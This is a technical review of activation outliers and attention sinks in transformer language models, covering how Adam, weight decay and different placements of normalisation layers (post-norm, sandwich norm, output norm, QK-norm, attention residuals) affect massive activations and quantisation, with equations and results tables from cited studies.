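Experiments suggest that Adam pushes large activations onto the coordinate axes that its updates depend on. He et al. trained pre-norm models of 130 million parameters whose norm layers had no gains, so that normalisation could not favour any channel. AdamW and AdaFactor, which both scale updates per coordinate, produced strong outlier features. Running each in rotated coordinates, as the optimiser SOAP does with AdamW, greatly reduced the outliers. A larger $\epsilon$, which weakens the per-coordinate scaling, also reduced them. In an image classifier that SGD and Adam trained at similar speeds, SGD produced fewer outliers than Adam.

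He et al. attribute the extreme outliers in large language models to the combination of pre-norm layers and per-coordinate optimisers. This is consistent with the example matrices, because similar tokens make high kurtosis possible and the optimiser affects whether the direction those tokens share lies along a channel.

However, Adam does not favour any particular channel. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m, an open model with public training checkpoints, each trained with a different random seed. No two versions shared any of their three largest channels at the sink token. In the standard version, the final top three were in place after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. A list of outlier channels from one trained model therefore cannot be used to identify those in another, even one with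 the same architecture.

### Massive activations as gradient regulators

The size of a residual vector has little effect on the forward pass of a pre-norm model, because the branches read normalised copies. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) propose in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that the size matters in the backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each activation and weight. They see massive activations as regulators that weaken an unusually large gradient at the sink.

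The large gradient comes from attention itself. A head's output for token $t$ is $\sum_j A_{t,j}v_j$, so by the chain rule the gradient on the value vector of token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{t,s}\,g_t$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss and $g_t$ is the gradient on the head's output for token $t$. Suppose 2,048 tokens each give half their attention to the first one. If their gradients all have the same size and direction, the first token's value vector receives 1,024 times the gradient of a single output. If the directions are random and independent, it still receives about 23 times as much, because $\sqrt{2{,}048\times0.5^2}\approx22.6$. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink.

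RMSNorm weakens the gradient on its way back to the residual stream. For $y=\text{RMSNorm}(x)$ with gains $\gamma$,

$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal L\|\le\frac{\max_j|\gamma_j|}{\text{rms}(x)}\,\|\nabla_y\mathcal L\|$$

so a residual vector ten times as large lowers the upper limit tenfold. Chen and colleagues measured the gradient at the normalised input of attention and compared the first token with the next 31. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the size of the gradient in the residual stream changed little across most attention branches, because RMSNorm weakened it most where the activations were largest.

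If massive activations respond to this gradient, weakening it by other means should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which shortens each value vector before attention averages it:

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v$$

with a learned constant $C$ for each head. It targets sinks because their value vectors are usually short. When $\|v\|^2$ is one hundredth of $C$, gradients passing back through the formula shrink to about 1% of their size in directions perpendicular to $v$ and about 3% along $v$. When $\|v\|^2$ is a hundred times $C$, they pass almost unchanged.

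V-scale also alters the forward pass, which could have affected the spikes. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control that leaves $v$ unchanged in the forward pass and scales only its gradient. In models of 0.3 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens, full V-scale lowered the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, but the first token's residual vector became clearly shorter. The control reduced massive activations by a similar amount, which is the best evidence for the account because it directly changed only the gradients.

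The V-scale model also performed better when activations were quantised to int8 with one fixed scale per tensor. At 1 billion parameters, the baseline's accuracy at retrieving facts from 2,048-token texts fell almost to zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its accuracy. With a separate scale for each token, both models stayed close to their 16-bit results, as expected if they differed mainly in spikes on a few tokens.

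The RMSNorm inequality shows that a large activation would weaken the gradient, but not how training produces one, since gradient descent lowers the loss and does not directly favour small gradients. The account also seems to conflict with another run by Sun and colleagues that computed the training loss only on token positions from 1,024 to 4,096. The sink ratio fell to 13.0%, yet the largest activation rose to 38,470, ten times the baseline. If sinks produce the pressure behind massive activations, fewer sinks should mean smaller activations. The conflict may not be real, because Sun and colleagues measured sinks over 64 tokens, far short of the positions on which this model was trained to predict. It could have had strong sinks further into the text.

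### Growth and weight decay

McClendon and colleagues studied what stops a massive activation from growing. Their experiments show weight decay opposing growth, although their paper's subtitle includes the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth". Most of the controlled runs trained a 51-million-parameter pre-norm model on about 2 billion tokens.

Let $w$ be the weights that write to a large channel. AdamW updates them by

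$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(\hat g+\lambda w)$$

where $\hat g$ is the gradient after Adam's scaling and $\lambda$ is now the weight-decay coefficient. Apart from a small term in $\eta^2$, the length of $w$ grows as long as

$$\tilde G=\frac{-\langle w,\hat g\rangle}{\|w\|^2}>\lambda$$

and stops growing when the two sides are equal. McClendon and colleagues assume that the channel's magnitude $m$ is proportional to $\|w\|$, and that the optimiser's push along $w$, which is $\|w\|\tilde G$, weakens as $1/m$. Then $\tilde G$ falls as $1/m^2$, and setting it equal to $\lambda$ gives a peak magnitude proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. Four times as much weight decay should halve the peak.

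In runs with $\lambda$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the fitted exponent was between −0.51 and −0.57, depending on the estimator. McClendon and colleagues chose the $1/m$ rule to match this exponent, so the agreement doesn't test the rule. The rule also implies that $\|w\|$ should grow with the square root of training time before the peak. It did, which is a better check.

When training resumed from a checkpoint near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate declined. This is direct evidence that weight decay controls the overall scale of the activations. The evidence that it controls the massive activation is weaker, because at a constant learning rate that activation levelled off instead of falling.

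Adam's scaling also matters. In Pythia-410m, the push from the raw gradient on the large channels was around $10^{-4}$, far below the decay coefficient of $10^{-2}$, so with the raw gradient alone these channels should have shrunk. After Adam's scaling, the push exceeded the decay for the large channels as a group but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) reports a similar balance after splitting the next AdamW step into the contributions of weight decay, the current gradient and the optimiser's accumulated state. Weight decay pushed massive activations down, but the accumulated state more than offset it. This calculation covers only the next step.

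Sun and colleagues found that removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 in a model more than a hundred times larger than the small one. The direction of this change agrees with the account above, but the ablation cannot test the square-root rule, which gives no finite peak at $\lambda=0$. Without weight decay, activations in the small model never peaked during the run, so 12,275 may be the level the larger model had reached when training ended. The smaller spike of 1,848 after 200 billion tokens also fits a rise followed by a decline.

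The results on learning-rate schedules are harder to reconcile. In the small model, the massive activation levelled off at a constant learning rate and declined under a falling one, which suggests that a constant rate should leave a larger spike. But Sun and colleagues found a larger spike with a falling rate (3,818) than with a constant one (2,870). The models differ too much in size and training length for this to refute the account, but it limits how well the small model's later behaviour can predict a large model's.

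The two accounts from 2026 could both be right, since sink gradients could cause outliers to grow while weight decay limits their size. McClendon and colleagues tested part of the gradient account by removing large channels one at a time. The gradient at the sink was roughly inversely proportional to the root mean square of the whole token vector, as the RMSNorm inequality suggests. Removing the largest channel changed that root mean square by only about 5% and had no special effect. In their small model, many channels were similar in size to the largest, whereas the longest-trained Pythia models have a few that are far larger than the rest. In Pythia-410m, the three largest channels held 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at the end of training. McClendon and colleagues could not find what determines which of the early large channels stay large.

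## Post-norm, sandwich norm and output norm

A pre-norm block doesn't limit what a branch adds to the residual stream, so an obvious remedy is to place a norm layer where the addition happens. Post-norm normalises the stream after each addition. Sandwich norm normalises both the input and the output of a branch, and output norm normalises only the output. Each placement limits a different quantity, and none rules out every kind of outlier.

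### The update equations

With $h_\ell$ as the residual stream before branch $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ as the branch, the post-norm update is

$$h_{\ell+1}=\text{Norm}\big(h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$$

the sandwich-norm update is

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+\text{Norm}\big(F_\ell(\text{Norm}(h_\ell))\big)$$

and the output-norm update is

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+\text{Norm}\big(F_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$$

RMSNorm limits the magnitude of its output in channel $j$ to $|\gamma_j|\sqrt d$, where $\gamma_j$ is the channel's gain and $d$ is the model width. In a post-norm model this limit applies to the residual stream itself, so at width 4,096 with gains of 1, no entry of the stream can exceed 64 after any branch. In sandwich-norm and output-norm models the limit applies only to what each branch adds, so the stream can still grow beyond it as these additions accumulate.

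None of the equations limits the raw output of a branch before the norm layer rescales it. That output could contain a value in the thousands, and its size would not be visible in the residual stream. Anyone who plans to quantise the raw output has to measure it separately.

### Post-norm limits size but not proportion

The original 2017 transformer used post-norm, the oldest of these designs, and so does BERT, where Kovaleva and colleagues found two outlier channels out of 768. At that width, post-norm with gains of 1 limits each entry's magnitude to about 28. This still allows outliers, because one entry can be near 28 while the rest are near zero. RMSNorm with gains of 1 also leaves each token's max-median ratio unchanged.

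He et al. confirmed that post-norm models that predict the next token also develop outliers. They trained models of about 130 million parameters, with six layers and a width of 768, on program code, and tracked the kurtosis of the stream entering the second layer. Kurtosis became large during training in both post-norm and pre-norm models. In pre-norm models, replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm did not prevent the rise, with or without gains, and the version without gains reached the highest kurtosis of all.

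Post-norm does affect which kind of outlier can raise kurtosis. If the gains are 1, every token in the stream has the same length, so a single spiking token cannot outweigh the others. Suppose a share $p$ of tokens have all their length in one channel, and the remaining tokens have entries of magnitude 1 everywhere. Kurtosis is then

$$\text{Kurt}=1+p^2(d-1)$$

At width 768, one such token in 128 gives a kurtosis of only about 1.05. A kurtosis of 100 requires about 36% of tokens to be like this. A large learned gain can also raise kurtosis, because it multiplies the same channel on every token. In either case, high kurtosis in a post-norm model indicates an outlier feature rather than a massive activation on the first token.

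Post-norm also has a cost in training. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, compared post-norm, pre-norm and sandwich norm at three model sizes. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds and searched over learning rates. This is the average loss on samples from C4, leaving out runs that diverged:

| Parameters | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Sandwich norm |
|---|---|---|---|
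| 400 million | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

A loss of 7.46 corresponds to a perplexity above 1,700, so the smallest post-norm models barely learned to predict text. Kim and colleagues attribute this to gradients that shrink as they pass backward through the norm layers on the main path, and they measured such shrinkage at the end of training. Because the post-norm models trained so badly, their activations are a poor guide to those of a well-tuned post-norm model.

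### Sandwich norm from CogView to Peri-LN

Sun and colleagues credit sandwich norm to CogView, a text-to-image transformer from 2021. Google later used it in its open language models Gemma 2 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025), and Gemma 3 also normalises queries and keys. The Allen Institute for AI chose output norm for OLMo 2 (2024), which normalises queries and keys too. Kim and colleagues observed that such models had adopted the extra norm layers with little explanation, and proposed the name Peri-LN because the layers surround the branch.

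They apply this name to both Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, but the two designs give their branches different inputs. Gemma 2 normalises the stream before each branch. OLMo 2 passes the stream unnormalised to the feed-forward branch and to the matrix that produces the value vectors, so a large entry in the stream reaches them without rescaling. Results for one design may therefore not carry over to the other.

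The case for sandwich norm rests on how the stream grows. If each branch adds a vector of roughly constant variance $\beta_0$, and these vectors point in unrelated directions, then

$$\text{Var}(h_{\ell+1})\approx\text{Var}(h_\ell)+\beta_0$$

and variance grows linearly with depth. With gains of 1 and a small starting vector, the root mean square after 64 branches is about $\sqrt{64}=8$. Kim and colleagues compared this with measurements on 1,000 text samples in models of 1.5 billion parameters. In the pre-norm model, variance grew linearly with depth at the start of training and exponentially later on. In the sandwich-norm model its growth stayed moderate throughout.

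These measurements provide only indirect evidence about outliers. Kim and colleagues use "massive activations" for the exponential growth of hidden states, but they reported overall magnitude and variance rather than kurtosis or max-median ratios. Magnitude and variance can grow quickly without outliers if every channel grows equally, and one channel can still dominate a stream that grows slowly.

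Their analysis of gradients explains why training became steadier. Let $u$ be the vector inside the feed-forward branch just before its last matrix $W$, and let $a$ be the raw output of the branch. In a pre-norm block the gradient on $W$ grows in proportion to $\|u\|$, so a huge internal activation causes a huge update. With a norm layer on the output, Kim and colleagues derive the limit

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|\le\frac{4\gamma\sqrt d\,\|u\|}{\|a\|}$$

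If $u$ becomes ten times as long without changing direction, $a$ also becomes ten times as long and the limit does not change. In post-norm, the denominator is $\|h+a\|$, so a large residual vector can push the gradient towards zero. The sandwich-norm models had fewer gradient spikes, and their benchmark scores varied less than half as much between seeds. At 3.2 billion parameters, their average score on five tests was 58.56, against 56.69 for pre-norm.

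The comparison is fair to pre-norm, since both designs used the learning rate at which pre-norm did best. Sandwich norm had the lower loss at all three sizes. Using it to reduce outliers therefore doesn't seem to harm model quality, at least up to this scale.

### How far the spikes fall

Sun and colleagues measured spikes and sinks directly. They changed the normalisation of their 7-billion-parameter baseline and kept the rest of the recipe:

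| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich norm, with QK-norm in place of the input norm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The third design combines an output norm with QK-norm, which normalises queries and keys before their dot product. Sun and colleagues take this design from the OLMo family. DynamicTanh replaces the norm layers with a bounded function that acts on each entry separately.

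Sandwich norm reduced the largest activation by a factor of seven, and the OLMo-style design by a factor of more than forty. These are single runs, but the differences are much larger than those Sun and colleagues found when they changed the learning rate, weight decay and $\beta_2$. The smallest spike in a pre-norm model across those changes was 1,447. The differences in perplexity are too small to confirm with single runs, although the gain from sandwich norm agrees with Kim and colleagues' results across five seeds.

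The third row does not establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys, because the change also removed the norm layer in front of the value vectors and the feed-forward branch. Without that layer, a spike would enter both at full size, which could discourage spikes for reasons unrelated to queries and keys.

### Why limiting each branch does not limit the stream

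Sun and colleagues explain the effect of sandwich norm by saying that the extra norm layer bounds each branch's output and so prevents unbounded accumulation. The first half is true, but the limit on the stream is far looser than the measured spikes. Adding up the limits for all earlier branches gives

$$|h_{\ell,j}|\le|h_{0,j}|+\sqrt d\,\sum_{k<\ell}\big|\gamma_j^{(k)}\big|$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $\gamma_j^{(k)}$ is the output gain of branch $k$ in channel $j$. The baseline has 64 branches and a width of 4,096. With gains of 1 and a negligible embedding, one branch can add at most 64 to a channel, so a spike of 520 needs at least nine branches that write to the same channel with the same sign. All 64 branches together could reach 4,096, which is more than the 3,818 in the pre-norm model.

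In pre-norm models, late branches cancel the spike before the final norm layer. If the same must happen in a sandwich-norm model, at most half of its branches can build the spike and the ceiling is 2,048, which is still about four times the measured value.

A spike also takes up some of the length available to each branch. With gains of 1, a branch output has a squared length of $d$, so adding $x$ to one channel uses a share $x^2/d$:

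| Branches that build a spike of 520 | Added by each | Share of each output's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 57.8 | 81% |
| 32 | 16.3 | 6.4% |
| 64 | 8.1 | 1.6% |

Building the spike with nine branches would displace most of what each could otherwise write for that token, whereas spreading it over 32 branches would displace very little. An output norm therefore limits a branch's other output much more when a spike is built in one step than when it is built gradually.

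The spike of 520 under sandwich norm is also close to the 688 and 637 in the two pre-norm networks where the spike grew gradually, one with linear feed-forward layers and one with none. This suggests that the output norm mainly stops the feed-forward branch from amplifying the spike in one step, though confirming this would require measuring how the spike grows from branch to branch.

### Large gains can loosen the limit

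The calculation so far assumes gains of 1. With a gain of 8.2 in one channel, a single fully aligned branch could add 525 to that channel. A large output gain would also create an outlier feature, because it multiplies the same channel on every token. If a branch's normalised output has a root mean square of 1 in every channel, a gain of 20 in one channel raises that channel's root mean square to 20.

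Sun and colleagues leave the gains out of their equations, reasoning that a linear layer follows every norm layer and can absorb them. This is correct for the pre-norm blocks they describe, but in sandwich norm and output norm, the output norm feeds directly into the residual stream. Its gains set the size of what enters the stream, so a check for outliers has to include them.

The gains may also change during training because larger gains would let late branches contribute more. With gains fixed at 1, the stream grows while each branch's contribution stays the same size. The 64th branch adds a vector with a root mean square of 1 to a stream with a root mean square of about 8, so its relative influence is small. Kim and colleagues tracked the output gains in a 400-million-parameter model and found that they started near 1 and came to vary with depth.

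In a separate test, they fixed every output gain at 1. At both 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the models still had fewer gradient spikes and a lower loss than pre-norm models, and learned gains lowered the loss only slightly more. Fixing the gains therefore puts a firm limit on each branch with little increase in loss, although Kim and colleagues did not test how it affects outliers.

### Massive activations in Gemma and OLMo

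Released models show that an output norm alone does not guarantee small activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, searched a wide range of open models for activations that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. They then set these activations to zero at the layer where they first appeared and measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These results are for texts that begin with the usual start marker:

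| Model | Norm placement | Original perplexity | Perplexity with massive activations at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | pre-norm | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | pre-norm | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sandwich | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | sandwich | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 1B | sandwich | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | sandwich | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| Gemma 3 12B | sandwich | 5.49 | 5.52 |
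| OLMo 2 7B | output norm with QK-norm | 5.76 | no massive activations found |

All five sandwich-norm models have massive activations. In Gemma 3 they exceed the 16-bit floating-point limit of about 65,000, so Owen and colleagues had to run these models in 32 bits. They cite an earlier investigation that traced the overflow to successive norm layers and found that the output norm produced the excessive values.

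Output norms with gains near 1 cannot produce such values. At width 4,096, passing 65,000 would take more than 1,000 fully aligned branches, far more than any Gemma 3 model has. Some output gains in Gemma 3 must therefore be large, or its embeddings must already contain very large values. The report of excessive values after the output norm supports the first explanation and shows that gains can completely undo the effect of sandwich norm, at least on absolute size.

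Encouragingly, Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, whereas its predecessor had them and depended heavily on them. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' version of the design, whose largest activation of 92 would also fall below the cut-off of 100. However, OLMo 2 differs from its predecessor in its training data and several other settings as well as its norm layers. The search could also have missed an outlier feature, since a channel with an activation of 50 on every token would not meet the criterion.

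The effect of setting massive activations to zero varies widely among the Gemma models. Perplexity hardly changes in three of them but rises by a factor of more than 12 in Gemma 2 2B and 25 in Gemma 3 4B. The same test also has little effect on some models with other designs, such as Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, where perplexity rises only from 6.08 to 6.23. The three harmless Gemma cases are therefore weak evidence that sandwich norm makes the activations less important. Owen and colleagues could not identify a property that reliably separates the harmless cases from the harmful ones.

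The test may favour models that build their massive activations gradually. Setting a value to zero at the layer where it first appears removes only what earlier branches have written, and later branches can write more. If a single early branch supplies nearly the whole value, later branches don't replace it. Owen and colleagues noticed a weak pattern in which models suffered most when their massive activations rose within the first few layers and then stayed level. In Falcon-2-11B, where they rise in several steps, the increase was only from 4.91 to 5.28. Because an output norm favours gradual construction, a small effect in this test is weak evidence that a sandwich-norm model doesn't need its massive activations.

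### Why the attention sinks remain

The sink ratio in Sun and colleagues' experiment fell only from 46.0% to 44.7% under sandwich norm, and to 42.0% in the OLMo-style design. In pre-norm models, a spike gives the first token a nearly constant key after normalisation, which helps heads to attend to it. A spike of 520 may still be large enough for this to work. After 32 branches with gains of 1, the other entries have a root mean square of about 5.7. The share of the token's squared length in the spike channel is then

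$$\frac{520^2/4{,}096}{520^2/4{,}096+32}\approx0.67$$

so one channel still accounts for two thirds of the vector. For a value of 92 the same calculation gives 6%. Several large channels could together hold more than this, and the actual gains may differ from 1. Even so, the OLMo-style run is much better evidence than the sandwich-norm run that sinks can exist without massive activations.

The softmax provides a reason for sinks that doesn't depend on where the norm layers are. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, consider a head that should contribute almost nothing for a given token. Suppose one available token has a value vector of length at most $c_0$, while all the others have a component of at least $c_1$ in some shared direction. If the head's output must not be longer than $\delta$, the attention weight $p$ on the token with the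 short value vector satisfies

$$p\ge\frac{c_1-\delta}{c_0+c_1}$$

Along the shared direction, the other tokens contribute at least $c_1(1-p)$, and the short value vector can cancel at most $c_0p$ of it. With $c_1=1$ and $c_0=\delta=0.1$, at least 82% of the attention must therefore go to the token with the short value vector. The argument fails if the other value vectors point in different directions, since they could then cancel each other.

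An output norm rescales the combined output of all attention heads to a fixed length, so with gains of 1 the attention branch cannot add a near-zero update to the residual stream. An individual head can still contribute little compared with the others, and an attention sink remains a convenient way to do this.

### Averaging the branches instead of adding them

Sandwich norm limits each addition but not their sum. Attention residuals, a design that the Kimi team proposed in 2026, do the reverse. They replace the running sum with a weighted average of everything that earlier layers produced:

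$$h_\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{i\to\ell}\,s_i,\qquad \alpha_{i\to\ell}\ge0,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1}\alpha_{i\to\ell}=1$$

where $s_0$ is the initial state and $s_i$ is the output of layer $i$. A second softmax, over layers instead of tokens, computes the weights $\alpha$. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so no entry of $h_\ell$ can be larger than the largest corresponding entry in any single $s_i$. Values cannot accumulate, but nothing in the equation limits the individual outputs.

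Luo and colleagues found that this change made outliers and sinks considerably worse. They call the combination of the two softmaxes dual normalisation, which is unrelated to the two norm layers of sandwich norm. They added attention residuals to pretrained models, trained them for another 500 steps and compared them with unmodified models that received the same additional training:

| Model | Residual design | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, 8-bit |
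|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | standard | 3.07 | 5.20 | 9.05 | 9.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | attention residuals | 91.71 | 84.43 | 8.98 | 30.19 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | standard | 3.16 | 4.77 | 10.65 | 11.50 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | attention residuals | 93.04 | 74.78 | 10.57 | 36.64 |

The models with attention residuals performed as well as the controls in 16-bit precision, but their perplexity tripled in 8-bit precision. An ordinary 16-bit evaluation would not have revealed this problem. Average attention on the start marker also rose from about 11% in both original models to 56% in Llama and 50% in Qwen3.

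Luo and colleagues attribute both effects to the requirement that each set of weights sum to one, which leaves no direct way to make the contribution zero. When they added a null option to both softmaxes, the Llama model's kurtosis fell to 3.03, its largest activation to 12.54 and its 8-bit perplexity to 9.36. This supports their explanation, although the largest activation was still more than twice that of the control.

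Luo and colleagues' absolute numbers are not comparable with those from other studies. They report a largest activation of 4.72 in the original Llama 3.2 1B, but Owen and colleagues found massive activations, which by definition exceed 100, in the same model. The two groups must have measured different tensors or aggregated them differently. Luo and colleagues also seem to have used the textbook kurtosis formula, which gives 3 for a normal distribution, rather than the one from He and colleagues, because they report a kurtosis near 3 in the unmodified models.

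The experiment also tests an abrupt change to a finished model. The pretrained weights had adapted to a running sum, and 500 steps may not be enough for them to adapt to an average. Luo and colleagues also used an unofficial implementation of attention residuals. A model that trains with attention residuals from the start could develop smaller outliers, so these results are a reason to test the design before adopting it, but they don't yet rule it out.

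## Normalising queries and keys

QK-norm rescales the query and key vectors just before their dot product. Developers adopted it to stop training runs from failing, so any effect on activation outliers is a by-product. It directly limits the attention logits but not the residual stream, so whether a model with QK-norm still develops activation spikes depends largely on its other norm layers.

### Logit growth and entropy collapse

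In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) report that while they were scaling up an image model, ViT-22B, versions with around 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand training steps. The attention logits had become so large that each token gave almost all its attention to a single other token. Normalising the queries and keys (QK-norm) stopped the divergence.

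Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention:

$$\text{Ent}_i=-\sum_j A_{i,j}\ln A_{i,j}$$

Attention entropy equals $\ln T$ when attention is spread evenly over $T$ tokens and 0 when one token receives all the attention. Suppose one key has a scaled logit $s$ and 4,095 other keys have a logit of 0. The last column below gives $A(1-A)$, the derivative of the first key's attention weight $A$ with respect to $s$.

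| Logit $s$ | Attention weight | Entropy | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 8.32 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 8.18 | 0.034 |
| 11.3 | 95.2% | 0.59 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 99.999% | 0.0002 | 0.000008 |

At a logit of 20 the softmax is saturated, so the attention weight barely responds to changes in the logit. Almost no gradient reaches the queries and keys, and training can hardly correct a head that attends to the wrong key. A strong attention sink doesn't require this saturation, because at a logit of 11.3 the key still receives nearly all the attention and the head can still learn.

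*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) proves a lower bound on attention entropy that behaves like $T\sigma e^{-\sigma}$ for large $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ reflects how large the logits can become. It also reports that entropy collapse and unstable training appear together, though this doesn't establish which causes the other.

Logits can grow quickly because each is a product of two learned quantities. Doubling all query and key weights quadruples every logit. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) suggests that this quadratic dependence may cause the instability, which it reproduces in small models. With normalised queries and keys, a 1.2-billion-parameter model could train at a learning rate of 0.3, a thousand times the rate in Sun and colleagues' baseline.

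### Versions of QK-norm

The method began in machine translation. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, divided each head's queries and keys by their lengths, which turns the dot product into a cosine, and multiplied the result by a learned number $g$:

$$z_{i,j}=g\,\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\|q_i\|\,\|k_j\|}$$

Henry and colleagues were concerned that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 760, 752 and 750 put 99.96% of the attention on the first key, although the first two differ by only about 1%. Cosines have the opposite problem, since values between −1 and 1 are too close together for softmax to give any token a weight near zero. They therefore started $g$ at $\log_2(L^2-L)$, where $L$ is the 97.5th percentile of sequence length in the training data. For their data, this gives about 12.3 to 12.6. BLEU, a standard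 measure of translation quality, rose by an average of 0.928 across five language pairs. They had also changed the baseline's other norm layers, so QK-norm may not account for the whole improvement.

Current language models usually apply RMSNorm with learned gains instead:

$$\hat q=\gamma_q\odot\frac{q}{\text{rms}(q)},\qquad \hat k=\gamma_k\odot\frac{k}{\text{rms}(k)},\qquad z_{i,j}=\frac{\hat q_i\cdot\hat k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

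*ViT-5* (2026) lists Qwen3 and Gemma 3 among the models that use QK-norm, and *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) adds OLMo 3. In the *ViT-5* image models, QK-norm improved accuracy modestly and made sharp jumps in the training loss rarer.

The root mean square can cover one head or all heads together. *SwiftQK* (2026) calls these headwise and layerwise normalisation. It notes that large models often split their heads across several processors, which must then exchange information before any of them can apply layerwise normalisation. The choice also affects how large the logits can become.

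Most current models mark a token's position with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of channels in the queries and keys. Rotation preserves length, so without gains a model can normalise before or after RoPE with the same result. (The normalised transformer *nGPT* (2024) nevertheless gives distortion by RoPE as one reason for normalising queries and keys.) With gains, the order matters unless both channels of each pair have the same gain. The image and video models that *VAR-Q* (2026) examines apply the gains before RoPE. If a pair then holds the values 10 and 1, a quarter turn changes them to −1 and 10, so the large value moves from one channel to the other as the position changes.

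### How large the logits can still become

With headwise RMSNorm, a query has a length of at most $\sqrt{d_h}\max_j|\gamma_{q,j}|$, and the same holds for a key with its own gains. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$|z_{i,j}|\le\frac{\|\hat q_i\|\,\|\hat k_j\|}{\sqrt{d_h}}\le\sqrt{d_h}\,\max_j|\gamma_{q,j}|\,\max_j|\gamma_{k,j}|$$

For heads of width 128 with gains of 1, the largest possible logit is $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$. At that logit, one key among 4,096 takes about 95% of the attention (third row of the table above), so QK-norm permits sinks. Narrower heads and longer texts reduce this share. At width 64, the largest logit is 8, and the key's share falls to 42%. At width 128 with 131,072 keys, the share is 38%. All these shares rise if the other keys have negative logits.

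Learned gains can raise this limit. If the largest query gain and the largest key gain both reach 3, the limit is nine times as high, about 102. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), which describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data, reports that QK-norm made training more stable, but that the learned gains and a separate query scale kept growing in one layer. The training loss stayed almost constant, so the growth was not visible there. The developers applied weight decay to the attention scale to discourage the growth.

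*IMU-1* (2026) replaces the per-channel gains with a single learned number that starts at 1, but its formula doesn't divide by $\sqrt{d_h}$. For heads of width 128, the initial limit on attention logits is therefore 128 rather than 11.3.

Layerwise normalisation sets a much looser limit on the logits because it fixes only the combined length of all the heads. With 32 heads of width 128 and gains of 1, the combined vector has a length of $\sqrt{4{,}096}=64$. If one head held all of that length in both the query and the key, its logit could reach $4{,}096/\sqrt{128}\approx362$.

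A milder version of this extreme case can happen in training. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes persistent logit growth in a model with OLMo 3's layerwise QK-norm and Muon, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a whole. A few heads came to dominate. Switching to headwise QK-norm, with all other training settings unchanged, suppressed the logit growth and the unusually large query and key norms. This is a reason to prefer the headwise version when combining Muon with QK-norm.

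### What changes in attention

The length of a query controls how sharply a token focuses its attention, and the length of a key controls how strongly a token attracts attention in general. QK-norm removes most of this information. Tao and colleagues measured how much models rely on key length by swapping key lengths between texts while keeping their directions fixed. In models of 190 million parameters, this raised the loss by 0.188 without QK-norm and by only 0.00012 with it. But their QK-norm was layerwise, so the model could still vary how it divided the total length among heads. When they swapped lengths separately for each head, the loss rose by 0.628 with QK-norm and 0.769 without it.

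Losing this information seems to do little harm. In five matched comparisons of models with 190 million to 7 billion parameters, QK-norm lowered the validation loss from 4.19 to 4.10 in the smallest model. It made no difference at 760 million and 1 billion parameters, and at 7 billion the loss was 2.90 with QK-norm and 2.89 without. The baselines all trained successfully, so these runs couldn't show QK-norm's main benefit, preventing failed runs.

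Attention to the first token hardly changed either. Tao and colleagues averaged it over all layers, heads and query positions in the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Text length | Even attention | Without QK-norm | With QK-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 12.7% | 22.5% | 21.1% |
| 128 | 4.2% | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 512 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

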